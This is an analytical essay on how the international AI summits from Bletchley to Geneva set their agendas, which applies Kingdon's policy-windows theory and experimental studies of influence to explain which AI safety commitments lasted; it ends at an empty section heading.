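# How summit agendas and policy windows shaped international AI safety commitments

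## The AI summits and how their agendas are set

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. Four have taken place since November 2023, in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. A government volunteers to host the next summit, sets its agenda, decides whom to invite, and tries to get its guests to agree on a text. The series has no founding treaty, and no international organisation runs it.

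The summit series began with a concern about "frontier AI". In *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government defined this as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. General-purpose models include the large language models behind chatbots, while narrow systems do one specific task. Because the definition sets no fixed level of capability, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 would not count now. The government acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition, and took it to cover the prevention and mitigation of almost any harm from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic. This broad definition gave later hosts plenty of room to interpret "safety" in their own way.

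### The four summits

The United Kingdom held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The UK also commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI and launched an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Ministers had planned for about 100 participants, and later accounts still give that number, but the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives approximately 150.

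South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video, and only ministers met in person. The Independent reported the nickname "mini virtual summit" and described the meeting as an interim one before the full summit in Paris. Leaders and ministers each issued a text. The UK Government's event page, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, also announced an international network of AI safety institutes and a set of safety commitments by companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

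France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. Fifty-eight countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The French government also announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a foundation that supports public goods such as open datasets.

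India scheduled the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi for 16 to 20 February 2026 (Rediff, *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026). Recorded attendance was 600,000. The summit was the first official AI summit in a "global majority" country, meaning one outside the rich West, and the first that people could attend without an invitation (Alanoca and Okolo, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, 2026). The Indian government used it to promote "middle powers" as a third force in AI. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced there that Geneva would host the 2027 summit. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

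Bletchley's attendance figure counts invited guests at closed discussions, while New Delhi's comes from an event open to a much wider public, so the figures can't be used to measure how the summits grew.

The official summit names went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", though the Seoul summit, held between the first two, was named only after the city. The agenda had already widened by Seoul, where safety was one of three priorities, alongside innovation and inclusivity, according to the UK Government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Alanoca and Okolo see a clear move in the later summits away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. They write as advocates for civil society, and they also complain that solidarity and societal impact were never central at any of the summits, including Bletchley. A summit's title is a weak guide to what happened to a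 particular proposal. For example, the companies that made promises at Seoul were due to present their plans for managing risk at the Paris summit, which was named for action. The next summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, is called the Geneva AI Summit, and its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

### How a host makes an agenda

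Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how the summits are organised. Their policy memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, has thirty authors, was finished before the Paris summit and drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier ones. Their view that the first two summits were a success calls for some caution, because they want the series to stay focused on the most advanced AI and one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chairs the scientific report that the British government commissioned at Bletchley. Their description of who decides what is more reliable, because the governments' own papers support it. The host sets the topics and the intended results, usually with advice from technical experts, and has the final say. It has also typically drawn up the guest list.

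A country that wants to host a summit first volunteers. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, told others at the Paris summit that Switzerland was interested. In *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the Swiss Federal Council then declared that it intended to host, saying it wanted to help shape the debate on AI governance and strengthen Switzerland's position as a centre of research and innovation. The Council worked with India on the preparations and, according to its *AI Summit 2027* (2026), left the final decision to the New Delhi summit.

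The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published in August, ten months before the event, announced the summit's theme and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry them out. It estimated that the main event would cost around CHF 6 million and promised that sponsors' money would not influence the official agenda. The council chose the theme and priorities itself, though Swiss officials had discussed possible aims with about 40 people from government, business, academia and civil society at a workshop in April, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

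The British preparations in 2023 were quicker. On 4 September, eight weeks before Bletchley, the government published five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI
- a process for international collaboration
- safety measures for individual organisations
- joint research, including on how to evaluate models
- a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do

It also narrowed the subject to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as the use of AI to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. The government thought misinformation, bias and mass automation should be handled by national governments and existing international processes.

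Those subjects still got a limited place on the agenda. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the programme that the UK Government published on 16 October, gave one of its four roundtables on risk to election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. The other three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. Another roundtable, on what developers should do to scale up responsibly, included risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk beyond which a company should not develop or deploy a model without further safeguards. A host's first choice of scope can therefore change, but anyone who wants to add a subject has to persuade the host.

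Envoys then carry the agenda abroad. The UK Government announced in September that two representatives of the prime minister, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, were starting talks with other countries and with AI companies. Diplomats use the word "sherpa" for a leader's personal representative who prepares a summit. Velasco and colleagues credit the sherpas with much of the result, since a prominent summit gives them leverage to extract promises. The Bletchley declaration came out on the first day of the summit, which suggests that the negotiators had all but finished it before the ministers arrived.

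The host can also choose the background reading for its guests. In the last week of October, the British government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and a guide to safety practices for developers. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their safety policies on the same day as the guide.

### Ministers in one session, leaders in another

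Bletchley and Seoul shared a two-part format. On the first day at Bletchley, all the invited countries took part at ministerial level, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. On the second day, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened a much smaller group. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. China had agreed to the declaration the day before but is not on this list. The small group backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release.

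The Seoul summit reversed the order of Bletchley's sessions. The UK Government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), puts the leaders' session on the first day and the ministers' session on the second. The leaders' group was the same one that met on Bletchley's second day. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement. Velasco and colleagues write that the same 28 participants came to both summits, but the lists of signatories differ. Brazil, China and Ireland agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul but were not on the Bletchley list.

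The format lets a host take a proposal that is too strong for the full group to the smaller one, where the governments are mostly allies and the companies are present, though fewer countries will then support it. France instead organised its summit into parallel tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture.

### What a summit can produce

The best-known product of a summit is a government declaration, which every signatory has to accept but which is not legally binding. Other countries can join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. The Bletchley paper on safety testing has a lower standing because it is a chair's statement, the host's own record of what a session concluded.

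Companies may sign a separate document. At Seoul, a group of AI developers promised to adopt safety frameworks, which are published rules for assessing severe risks from their models and responding to them. Such voluntary commitments are public but not legally binding. Any pressure to keep them comes from publicity and from having to face the same people again. For example, the hosts of the Seoul leaders' session asked some participants to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley promises.

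A host can also commission a report. According to the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley supported a scientific review of frontier AI, and the British government appointed Bengio to lead it, with a writing group of academics and an advisory panel from the participating countries. The first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, appeared in January 2025, days before the Paris summit. The report is not binding, but it has its own chair, authors and publication date.

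Finally, a government can set up a new public body. The United Kingdom needed no other country's consent to launch its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, whose first task was to have its tests ready in time for the next generation of models. The United States announced its own institute at about the same time. By early 2025, the international network of these institutes had members from nine countries and the European Union, though some members were not called AI safety institutes.

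A summit host can leave a sentence from last year's declaration out of this year's without anyone having to vote it down, but an institute ends only if the government that funds it closes it or gives it other work.

### What passes from one summit to the next

Unlike many international meetings, the AI summits have no secretariat, or permanent office to keep records, track promises and help prepare the next agenda. Velasco and colleagues think this loose arrangement helped at first, because leaders put more effort into a summit they could shape themselves, but they warn that topics can shift sharply from year to year and that a new host may neglect work already under way. Overlap between hosts provides some continuity. The United Kingdom helped run the Seoul summit, Modi co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting his own, and the Swiss prepared theirs with India. Deadlines can also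 carry work from one summit to the next, as when companies at Seoul agreed to present their frameworks in Paris.

In its chair's summary of the Bletchley summit, the British government recorded eight topics for later summits to revisit, most of them more ambitious than anything in the declaration. Some participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law eventually. Participants also suggested that developers should, in certain circumstances, have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and that governments should test models early in training. One proposed an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants agreed to return to these ideas in South Korea and France, but no office was responsible for putting them on the agenda.

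The British institute and the scientific report both came out of the same two-day summit and continued after it ended. The host's control over the agenda therefore cannot fully explain why some safety proposals lasted and others did not.

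## Kingdon's theory of policy windows and what it predicts for summits

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to explain why the US government takes up a subject at one time and not another. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mostly in health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. He concluded that a good idea can wait for years. It advances when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a proposal ready, the political situation is favourable, and somebody connects the three before attention moves elsewhere.

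Researchers call this theory the multiple-streams framework. It suggests that one safety proposal could succeed at a summit where another failed because only the first was ready when the opportunity came.

### The garbage can

Kingdon adapted a model that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972, with universities as their main example. They called such organisations "organised anarchies" because the members disagree about what they want, only partly understand how the organisation works, and take part in some decisions but not others. They compared any meeting about to make a choice to a garbage can into which people throw their problems and favourite solutions. The result depends on what else has been thrown in at the time. For example, a dean who has long wanted a computing centre might offer it as the answer to falling enrolment one year and to a budget dispute the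 next.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis (2024), in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, list six features of these organisations: ambiguity, limited time, unclear preferences, poor understanding of the process, changing participants, and problems and solutions that develop separately. Ambiguity means people can see the same situation in several ways. It differs from uncertainty because more information does not remove it. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, give the example of COVID-19, which a government could treat as a public health, civil rights or economic issue. A minister can likewise see advanced AI as a security threat, a source of growth or a cause of inequality between countries, and better tests of the models will not settle which view takes priority.

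The model also assumes that most policymakers start without firm views on which policy they want, although they know they want to stay in power. This gives the people around them room to persuade them.

### Problems, proposals and politics

In Kingdon's theory, three "streams" run through a political system, largely independently of each other.

The problem stream consists of conditions that officials might come to see as problems needing action. A worsening indicator, a disaster, a crisis or bad news about an existing programme can draw their attention. Kingdon's followers call a sudden event of this kind a "focusing event". A symbol can also attract attention, as when campaigners used Knut, a polar bear born in the Berlin Zoo, to highlight global warming. But somebody still has to persuade officials that a condition is a political problem and that they should act on it.

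The policy stream is the stock of proposals that civil servants, academics, interest groups and consultants have worked out and argued over. Kingdon compared it to a "primeval soup" in which ideas collide, combine and mostly die. The ones that last tend to meet four criteria:

- Specialists think the proposal is technically feasible.
- It fits their values.
- Its cost is tolerable.
- The public and politicians are likely to accept it.

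Meeting these criteria takes time. Advocates give speeches, circulate papers and revise their proposals after criticism, until an idea that once sounded odd becomes familiar. Kingdon called this "softening up". Their audience includes both the specialists and the politicians who will eventually decide. Attention to a problem can jump within days, but a workable proposal can take years to develop, so its supporters usually have to start before anyone asks for it.

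The politics stream contains elections, changes of government, organised interests and what Kingdon called the national mood. Politicians' beliefs about the mood matter more than the mood itself. Reimut Zohlnhöfer, one of the theory's developers, found that leading German politicians misjudged the national mood when they reformed the labour market in the early 2000s.

### Windows and the people who use them

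A policy window is a short period in which advocates can push a proposal onto the agenda or into a decision. Herweg and colleagues specify that a window can open in the problem stream, for example through a crisis, or in the politics stream, through a change of government or mood. It cannot open in the policy stream, so a better draft of a proposal cannot open a window, though it may help once one is open.

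How advocates argue depends on what opened the window. After a crisis, they present their proposal as the answer to the problem the crisis raised. After an election, they argue that it fits the new government's programme, and may have to find a new problem for it to solve. Kingdon uses the term "coupling" for joining a proposal to a problem and a political opportunity.

Most windows are hard to predict, but some open on a schedule, such as when a budget is up for renewal. A summit with a fixed date is a scheduled window too. Advocates know when the ministers will meet and can plan backwards from the date, but they can't know which government will be in office by then or what will be in the news.

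Kingdon called the people who do the coupling policy entrepreneurs. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, quote his short definition, "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". His fuller definition is people willing to invest their time, energy, reputation or money in promoting a position. They can work inside or outside government, so researchers have to recognise them by what they do. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, a draft guide to using the theory, give the examples of Lisa Jackson, who as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency made far more speeches on climate change than her predecessors, and Ken Livingstone, who as mayor of London staked his re-election on the success of the congestion charge.

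Policy entrepreneurs are not necessarily wiser than the officials they lobby. They may have come across their proposal by chance, or promote it to advance their careers. They also can't create opportunities at will, and Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave". In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017), Cairney argues that the successful ones tell a persuasive story about a problem, have a feasible solution ready in advance and adapt their strategy to the window. Unsuccessful entrepreneurs may have had the same habits, so the list can't establish that the habits cause success.

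### Getting attention and getting a decision

Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the list of subjects officials are paying attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. He was mainly interested in how subjects reach these lists. Later researchers extended the theory to the decision itself.

In Herweg and colleagues' version, a proposal that reaches the decision agenda opens a second window, the "decision window". A politician in a leading position, such as the responsible minister, then has to put together a majority. He or she may offer concessions, bargain across several subjects in a package deal, or present the proposal in a way that hides what opponents would dislike. The policy entrepreneur may have no part in this stage, and the proposal may end up weaker.

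The distinction affects what counts as success at a summit. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts an idea as successfully adopted only when a government has formally made it public policy. By that standard, a sentence in a summit declaration achieves very little. Jakobsson (2021), in *How Climate-Induced Migration Entered the UN Policy Agenda in 2007–2010*, argues for a lower standard in international politics, where binding decisions are rare and a declaration of intent can be the main thing governments produce.

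Jakobsson's case shows why the lower standard can be reasonable. The UN Environment Programme had written about "environmental refugees" in 1985, but the topic remained a specialist one until 2007. In 2010, governments negotiating on climate change agreed to a paragraph that made no substantial commitment and only invited countries to improve their understanding and cooperation on migration caused by climate change. Yet a consultative forum followed in 2011 and a task force in 2015, and some of their language reappeared in the UN's 2018 compact on migration. Jakobsson traced the early part of this history by interviewing 28 practitioners and academics, 16 of whom had been centrally involved. She conducted the interviews between 2016 and 2021, by which time people may have remembered the events as more orderly than they were.

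### What reviews of the research found

Kingdon's theory is very popular, but many of the studies that cite it barely use it. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes a review by Michael Jones and others of 1,933 citations since 2000. The review found 311 applications of the theory, about one in six, most of them superficial.

Cairney and Jones then read 41 articles, most of them from a list of good examples compiled by Nikolaos Zahariadis, a leading developer of the theory. They found that even in this group few articles connected their results with wider research on policymaking, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. They blame a low "barrier to entry", because a researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and publish a case study without a codebook or a hypothesis.

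The newer count by DeLeo and colleagues covers English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022. Of the 3,459 that cited the framework, fewer than one in ten (334) stated in their abstracts that they applied, tested or examined it. The annual number of these articles rose from 19 to 59 over the period. Health was the subject of 94 and governance of 84, while 12 covered technology and two covered foreign relations. Thirty-eight studied international or regional bodies, including the European Union, the United Nations and the International Olympic Committee. AI summits therefore differ greatly from the settings where researchers have used the theory most. The counts also don't measure how often the theory's predictions came true.

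Jones's team complained that researchers used Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. Definitions of "window", for example, vary. For Herweg and colleagues, a window opens because something has changed in the problem or politics stream, and an entrepreneur may then fail to use it. Jakobsson defines a window as a period in which conditions in all three streams favour an issue and entrepreneurs help it make a substantial leap. Under Jakobsson's definition, a window can hardly be missed, because the issue's advance is part of what defines it.

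Advocates sometimes apply the theory even more loosely. *New Global Governance Window*, an essay on how poorer countries could gain influence over AI, argues that a policy window is open because a clear problem, political will and solutions have converged. It also concedes that there are fewer workable solutions than Kingdon's theory requires, and that its claim of an open window may be overconfident.

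Little of this has been resolved. After specialists met in Dublin in 2024, a panel proposal published by the International Public Policy Association still called for more standard definitions, tests of existing hypotheses and more quantitative work.

### From Washington to a summit

Researchers adapting Kingdon's theory for use outside the United States have worked mainly on the European Union. Ackrill, Kay and Zahariadis reviewed early attempts in *Ambiguity, multiple streams, and EU policy*, and Nicole Herweg later worked out EU equivalents for each of Kingdon's terms. Cvetkovska (2021) summarises these equivalents in *Artificial intelligence on the European Commission's agenda*, a bachelor's thesis on the origins of the EU's AI law. The politics stream is ready when the European Commission commits itself to a policy area. The EU version omits the national mood because the EU has no real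 public sphere of its own and much of its business is too technical for the public to notice. A new Commission or its annual work programme can open a scheduled window.

Kingdon's theory needs larger changes to fit an AI summit, partly because a summit cannot legislate. Jakobsson replaces the national mood with a "public mood" that includes the values of policymakers and organisations, and counts new leaders of international organisations, as well as new national governments, as political changes. At the AI summits, a change of host takes the place of a change of leadership.

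Summits also don't put proposals to a vote. A proposal in Congress needs only a majority, but a summit host needs the consent of every government whose signature it wants. A single reluctant government can get a sentence softened or refuse to sign altogether, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. At a summit, Kingdon's fourth criterion, likely political acceptance, therefore means that no important guest objects strongly.

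Electoral pressure is also weaker at summits. The draft guide by Herweg and colleagues treats a threat to a government's re-election as the best sign that a problem will get attention. Leaders at a summit answer to different electorates, or to none, and few of their voters will judge them on its declaration. Public concern about AI may still reach the summit through the host's domestic politics. In *Multilevel reinforcing dynamics*, Rietig (2021) argues that fully understanding the Paris climate agreement of 2015 or the EU's Green Deal of 2019 requires considering how European and international politics interact. By the same reasoning, a government might use a summit to strengthen an existing domestic plan, or use that plan to lead the summit.

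The host's power is a harder problem for the theory, because Kingdon assumed that the streams were independent. At Bletchley, the British government influenced all three, since it chose the subject, the background reading and the guests. The closest parallel in the literature may be Herweg and colleagues' work on autocracies, where the leader's approval is the main criterion for a proposal and people try to draw the leader's attention to problems instead of the public's. Advocates at a summit must also persuade one central decision-maker, though the host has less power than an autocrat because its guests can refuse to sign.

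Herweg and her co-authors reply that the streams need not actually be independent. Researchers can treat them as if they were, to see what each contributes. This works well enough for telling the story of a summit but less well for testing the theory, since a problem that the host promoted to suit its own plans is poor evidence that the problem stream had independent influence.

### Can the theory be wrong?

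Critics say the framework can explain any outcome after the fact. Its users can attribute a proposal's success to an open window and a skilful entrepreneur, and its failure to a closed window or streams that were not ready. Paul Cairney and Zahariadis, who both use the theory, warned that it could become a "deus ex machina".

Policy entrepreneurs are especially easy to find in hindsight. Kingdon thought one could nearly always name the few people who had been central to moving a subject up the agenda. But someone was probably working just as hard for many subjects that never moved up it, and researchers seldom look for those people.

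The theory's defenders have answered by stating it more precisely. Their core hypothesis is that agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. The draft guide by Herweg and colleagues gives a test for each part. The problem stream is ready if an indicator, event or feedback has drawn policymakers' attention to a condition and somebody has persuaded them that it is a problem. The policy stream is ready if at least one proposal meets the criteria for survival. The politics stream is ready if a key policymaker actively supports the proposal and is willing to seek a majority for it. The guide also recommends studying windows that opened but led to no change.

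These are good replies, but they leave two difficulties. First, a proposal's survival depends partly on whether decision-makers are receptive to it, and a researcher who infers their receptiveness from their decision has assumed the answer. Second, the hypothesis only concerns likelihood, so a single surprising case cannot refute it, and the four AI summits to date are too few to estimate likelihoods. Comparing the many proposals considered for each summit is more promising, because they faced the same host, guests and news. Their outcomes were not independent, though, since negotiators could trade one proposal for another.

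### Five predictions for the AI summits

A fair test has to classify each proposal using documents written before the result was known. Applied this way, the theory leads to five predictions, the last of which relies on the later work on decisions.

Kingdon's theory predicts that proposals specialists worked out before the window opened should enter the summit text in a specific form and survive, while those that governments leave to be worked out later should lapse. A proposal counts as worked out if a document from before the host announced its summit already set out who would do what. The evidence would go against the prediction if negotiators invented a lasting commitment within a few weeks, or if prepared proposals lapsed as often as vague ones. One reason for doubt is that the UN paragraph on migration was vague but still had results. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study long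 periods of stable policy broken by sudden change, also argue that radical ideas need less softening up where there is little commitment to existing policies, as was the case at the first AI summit.

Kingdon's theory predicts that summit texts will change after shocks and changes of government, not when proposals improve. If a leading country elects a government with other priorities, a safety proposal that suited its predecessor should lose support even if the evidence for it has grown. Its supporters would then try to link it to something the new leaders care about, such as national security or public trust. The prediction would be weakened if a text kept its safety content after such a change, or if drafts had begun to lose that content beforehand.

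Among equally ready proposals, those that are cheap and widely acceptable should keep firmer wording than those that threaten budgets, sales or national control. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found a similar pattern in 63 US federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, which often endorsed ethical aims in general terms without turning them into specific policies. Schiff suggests that privacy did better than inequality because officials could imagine a technical fix for it, and because reducing inequality might conflict with the government's aims for innovation. He calls these explanations preliminary, and documents alone can't show why officials left something out. At the summits, the prediction would fail if expensive or contentious proposals kept firm wording as often as cheap, widely acceptable ones. Researchers would have to judge each proposal's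 cost and acceptability from what governments and companies wrote at the time. Otherwise, they could call any defeated proposal too expensive or too contentious.

The theory predicts that every proposal that got in had a policy entrepreneur who worked on it before the summit and a minister, leader or envoy who took it up. If officials instead copied a proposal from an earlier text without anyone pressing for it, that would count against the theory. Evidence that rejected proposals had equally active and well-connected supporters would be more damaging. This is hard to establish, because failed campaigns leave fewer records and their organisers have less reason to give interviews.

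Finally, proposals should outlast a change of host if, while the window was open, they were taken on by a person or body with the money, staff or authority to continue the work. A sentence that nobody is responsible for should fade when another government drafts the next text. The prediction would be wrong if such sentences kept returning under different hosts, or if funded bodies abandoned their safety work as soon as the political mood changed. It would be partly wrong if an institute kept its budget but took up other work, so counting the surviving institutes is not enough to test it.

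### Rival explanations

Summit commitments can also be explained without policy windows or entrepreneurs. Kingdon's politics stream is broad enough to include nearly all of these other explanations, so describing a summit in his terms does not show that his theory explains it. The theory adds something only if the preparation and promotion of a proposal explain part of the outcome that the participants' interests do not.

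The simplest rival explanation is that the host's interests alone determine what a summit produces. A government holds a summit to gain prestige, attract investment or lead a debate, and keeps whatever proposals serve that purpose. Both this explanation and Kingdon's predict that proposals the host dislikes will fail. They differ when the host badly wanted a proposal that nobody had worked out. If the host could turn it into a lasting commitment anyway, preparation mattered less than Kingdon thought, but if the host had to settle for something weaker that was already available, its interests alone don't explain the outcome.

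Great-power competition is another possible explanation. The United States and China may accept only promises that leave them free to compete or that restrain the other side more. If so, summit texts would weaken as rivalry grew, and proposals to limit the most capable models would fail however well prepared they were. Comparing proposals that would restrict both powers about equally would help test this. If the prepared ones did better than the rest, competition alone does not explain the outcomes.

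Company interests are harder to separate from Kingdon's account, because companies also prepare proposals. Both explanations predict that a promise to do what a developer already does will survive, because it is feasible, cheap and ready. The companies that published safety policies before Bletchley, for example, may have softened up the governments, or the governments may have asked for the policies, so the order of events matters. A promise that made companies change their practice against their stated wishes would be evidence against the company-interest explanation, while a text that only repeated their existing practice would support it.

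The last rival explanation is a shared expert community. If the same researchers advised the governments, worked with the companies and wrote the scientific reports, similar ideas could have reached every delegation without a campaign. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream*, help make this explanation more precise by distinguishing three groups. An epistemic community shares knowledge and beliefs about a problem, an instrument constituency promotes a particular policy tool, and an advocacy coalition fights for a political result. Agreement on the dangers of frontier AI would not by itself explain why governments chose institutes over, say, licences for developers. Shared expertise might also explain continuity between summits better than a sudden change in the texts, unless the experts changed their minds or the hosts stopped listening to them.

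## Experiments and statistical studies of influence on AI agendas

A few political scientists have tried to measure influence over AI policy directly, either by sending politicians different messages and comparing the responses, or by counting what politicians, journalists and the public wrote from week to week. Most studies that apply Kingdon's theory, by contrast, begin after a decision, when the researcher already knows who won. The direct studies are mostly about the United States and do not cover the summits, but they test steps that any campaign for a summit commitment has to go through, starting with getting a politician's attention.

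### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. The emails gave some information and an invitation to a webinar that December. The researchers randomly varied the rest of the content, which was one of three kinds:

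- a narrative, such as the story of growing competition between the United States and China, or of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software
- expert information, meaning neutral facts about AI with accompanying fact sheets
- basic background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control

Each kind of email came in two versions, one emphasising economic and technological competition and the other ethical and social implications, making six in all. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

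In the email experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 per cent over the control, and narratives raised it by 34 per cent. The researchers concluded that narratives worked as well as expertise, even on a subject as technical as AI. Emails with an ethical framing also did as well as those with an economic one, among legislators of both parties.

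This is good evidence about the emails. The researchers assigned them at random and registered the design in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable measure afterwards. But the percentages are relative to the control. If five in every 100 control offices had responded, an increase of 34 per cent would mean fewer than seven. The control email also linked only to a general website, so part of the increase may have come from offering a more specific link. Every office got an email, so the experiment compared messages with each other rather than with no email.

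Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The second pattern is a reason to doubt that the same emails would do as well now that AI is more familiar. However, the researchers could not assign laws to states at random, so something else about those states may explain the higher engagement there.

Other trials suggest that a story's effect depends on who tells it. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials by researchers at Penn State University, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. The researchers sent fact sheets on substance use to federal and state politicians who had already shown an interest in the subject. In the first two trials, a story about the sender's own experience or motives led more recipients to click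 on the fact sheet. In later trials the sender told somebody else's story, and recipients were less likely to open the emails, answer them or click. The think tank's story about Robert Williams was also about somebody else, but politicians may expect a think tank to report on other people, or stories may help most when the reader knows little about the subject.

A click may also mean only that an email looked relevant. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four more trials, on subjects such as COVID-19 and police violence. Engagement most often rose when the researchers put the legislator's name or district in the subject line, or wrote to members of the relevant committee. How common the problem was in the recipient's state made little difference. This fits Kingdon's view that a bad indicator does not become a political problem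 by itself.

### From attention to public support

Attention does little for an advocate unless it leads to support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, studied how state legislators responded to messages about public investment in childcare. They had expected narratives to increase support, but found that narratives could reduce it.

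In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether expert information wins legislators' public support for a policy. They ran four field experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, with real lobbyists and legislation. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who worked as an advocate and had strong relationships in the legislature briefed randomly chosen legislators in person on bills to help veterans. A member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information. The researchers then checked which of the 16 bills each legislator had co-sponsored.

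The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. The staff member's briefings raised support by over ten percentage points in a simple comparison, and by about four once the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges and universities in a northern state sent legislators information about funding programmes and asked for supportive tweets. The information had no detectable effect either. In the last experiment no legislator tweeted, with or without the email, so tweets may have been too rare to be a sensitive measure.

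Camp and colleagues think legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and more willing to trust a neutral insider. The comparison involved only one advocate and one staff member, so the difference may be due more to the two people than to their jobs. If the result holds more widely, a plan for testing AI models might do better coming from one of a summit host's own officials, or from a scientist the host appointed, than from a campaign group with the same evidence.

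### Did ethical aims displace economic ones?

Schiff studied the accumulated result of attempts at influence, such as emails and briefings, in the 63 US federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by subject. Of three themes, innovation was the most frequent in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. Almost as many documents discussed ethics (57) as innovation (59), while 37 discussed geopolitics.

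Ethical aims got more space than geopolitical ones but did not displace economic ones. The officials who wrote the documents often treated ethics as a means to an economic end. For example, they argued that public trust would speed up the adoption of AI. The problem they mentioned most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits, which means that, in Kingdon's terms, a missed opportunity had become a problem needing action.

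The events they cited were even more one-sided. Nearly 96 per cent involved developments such as technical advances, adoption by industry and military rivalry. The documents rarely mentioned scandals over wrongful arrests, self-driving car crashes, or the public warnings about AI by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. At least in these documents, a well-publicised warning was not enough to put a danger on the agenda.

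Schiff placed safety in an intermediate category because officials often discussed it in terms of strategic or economic goals and seldom in terms of harm to people. Anyone counting mentions of safety in a summit text would face the same difficulty. Schiff did all the labelling alone, and another reader might have drawn the categories differently. His documents also came mainly from the executive branch, so they provide little evidence of what Congress or lobbyists wanted.

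The public had a small role in the documents. Twenty-four proposed public engagement, usually in general terms, while plans to involve experts often specified roles, institutions and even timelines. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, the dissertation that brought together his early work on the subject, Schiff (2022) concluded that the American AI agenda remained primarily expert-driven.

### Does public discussion lead politicians?

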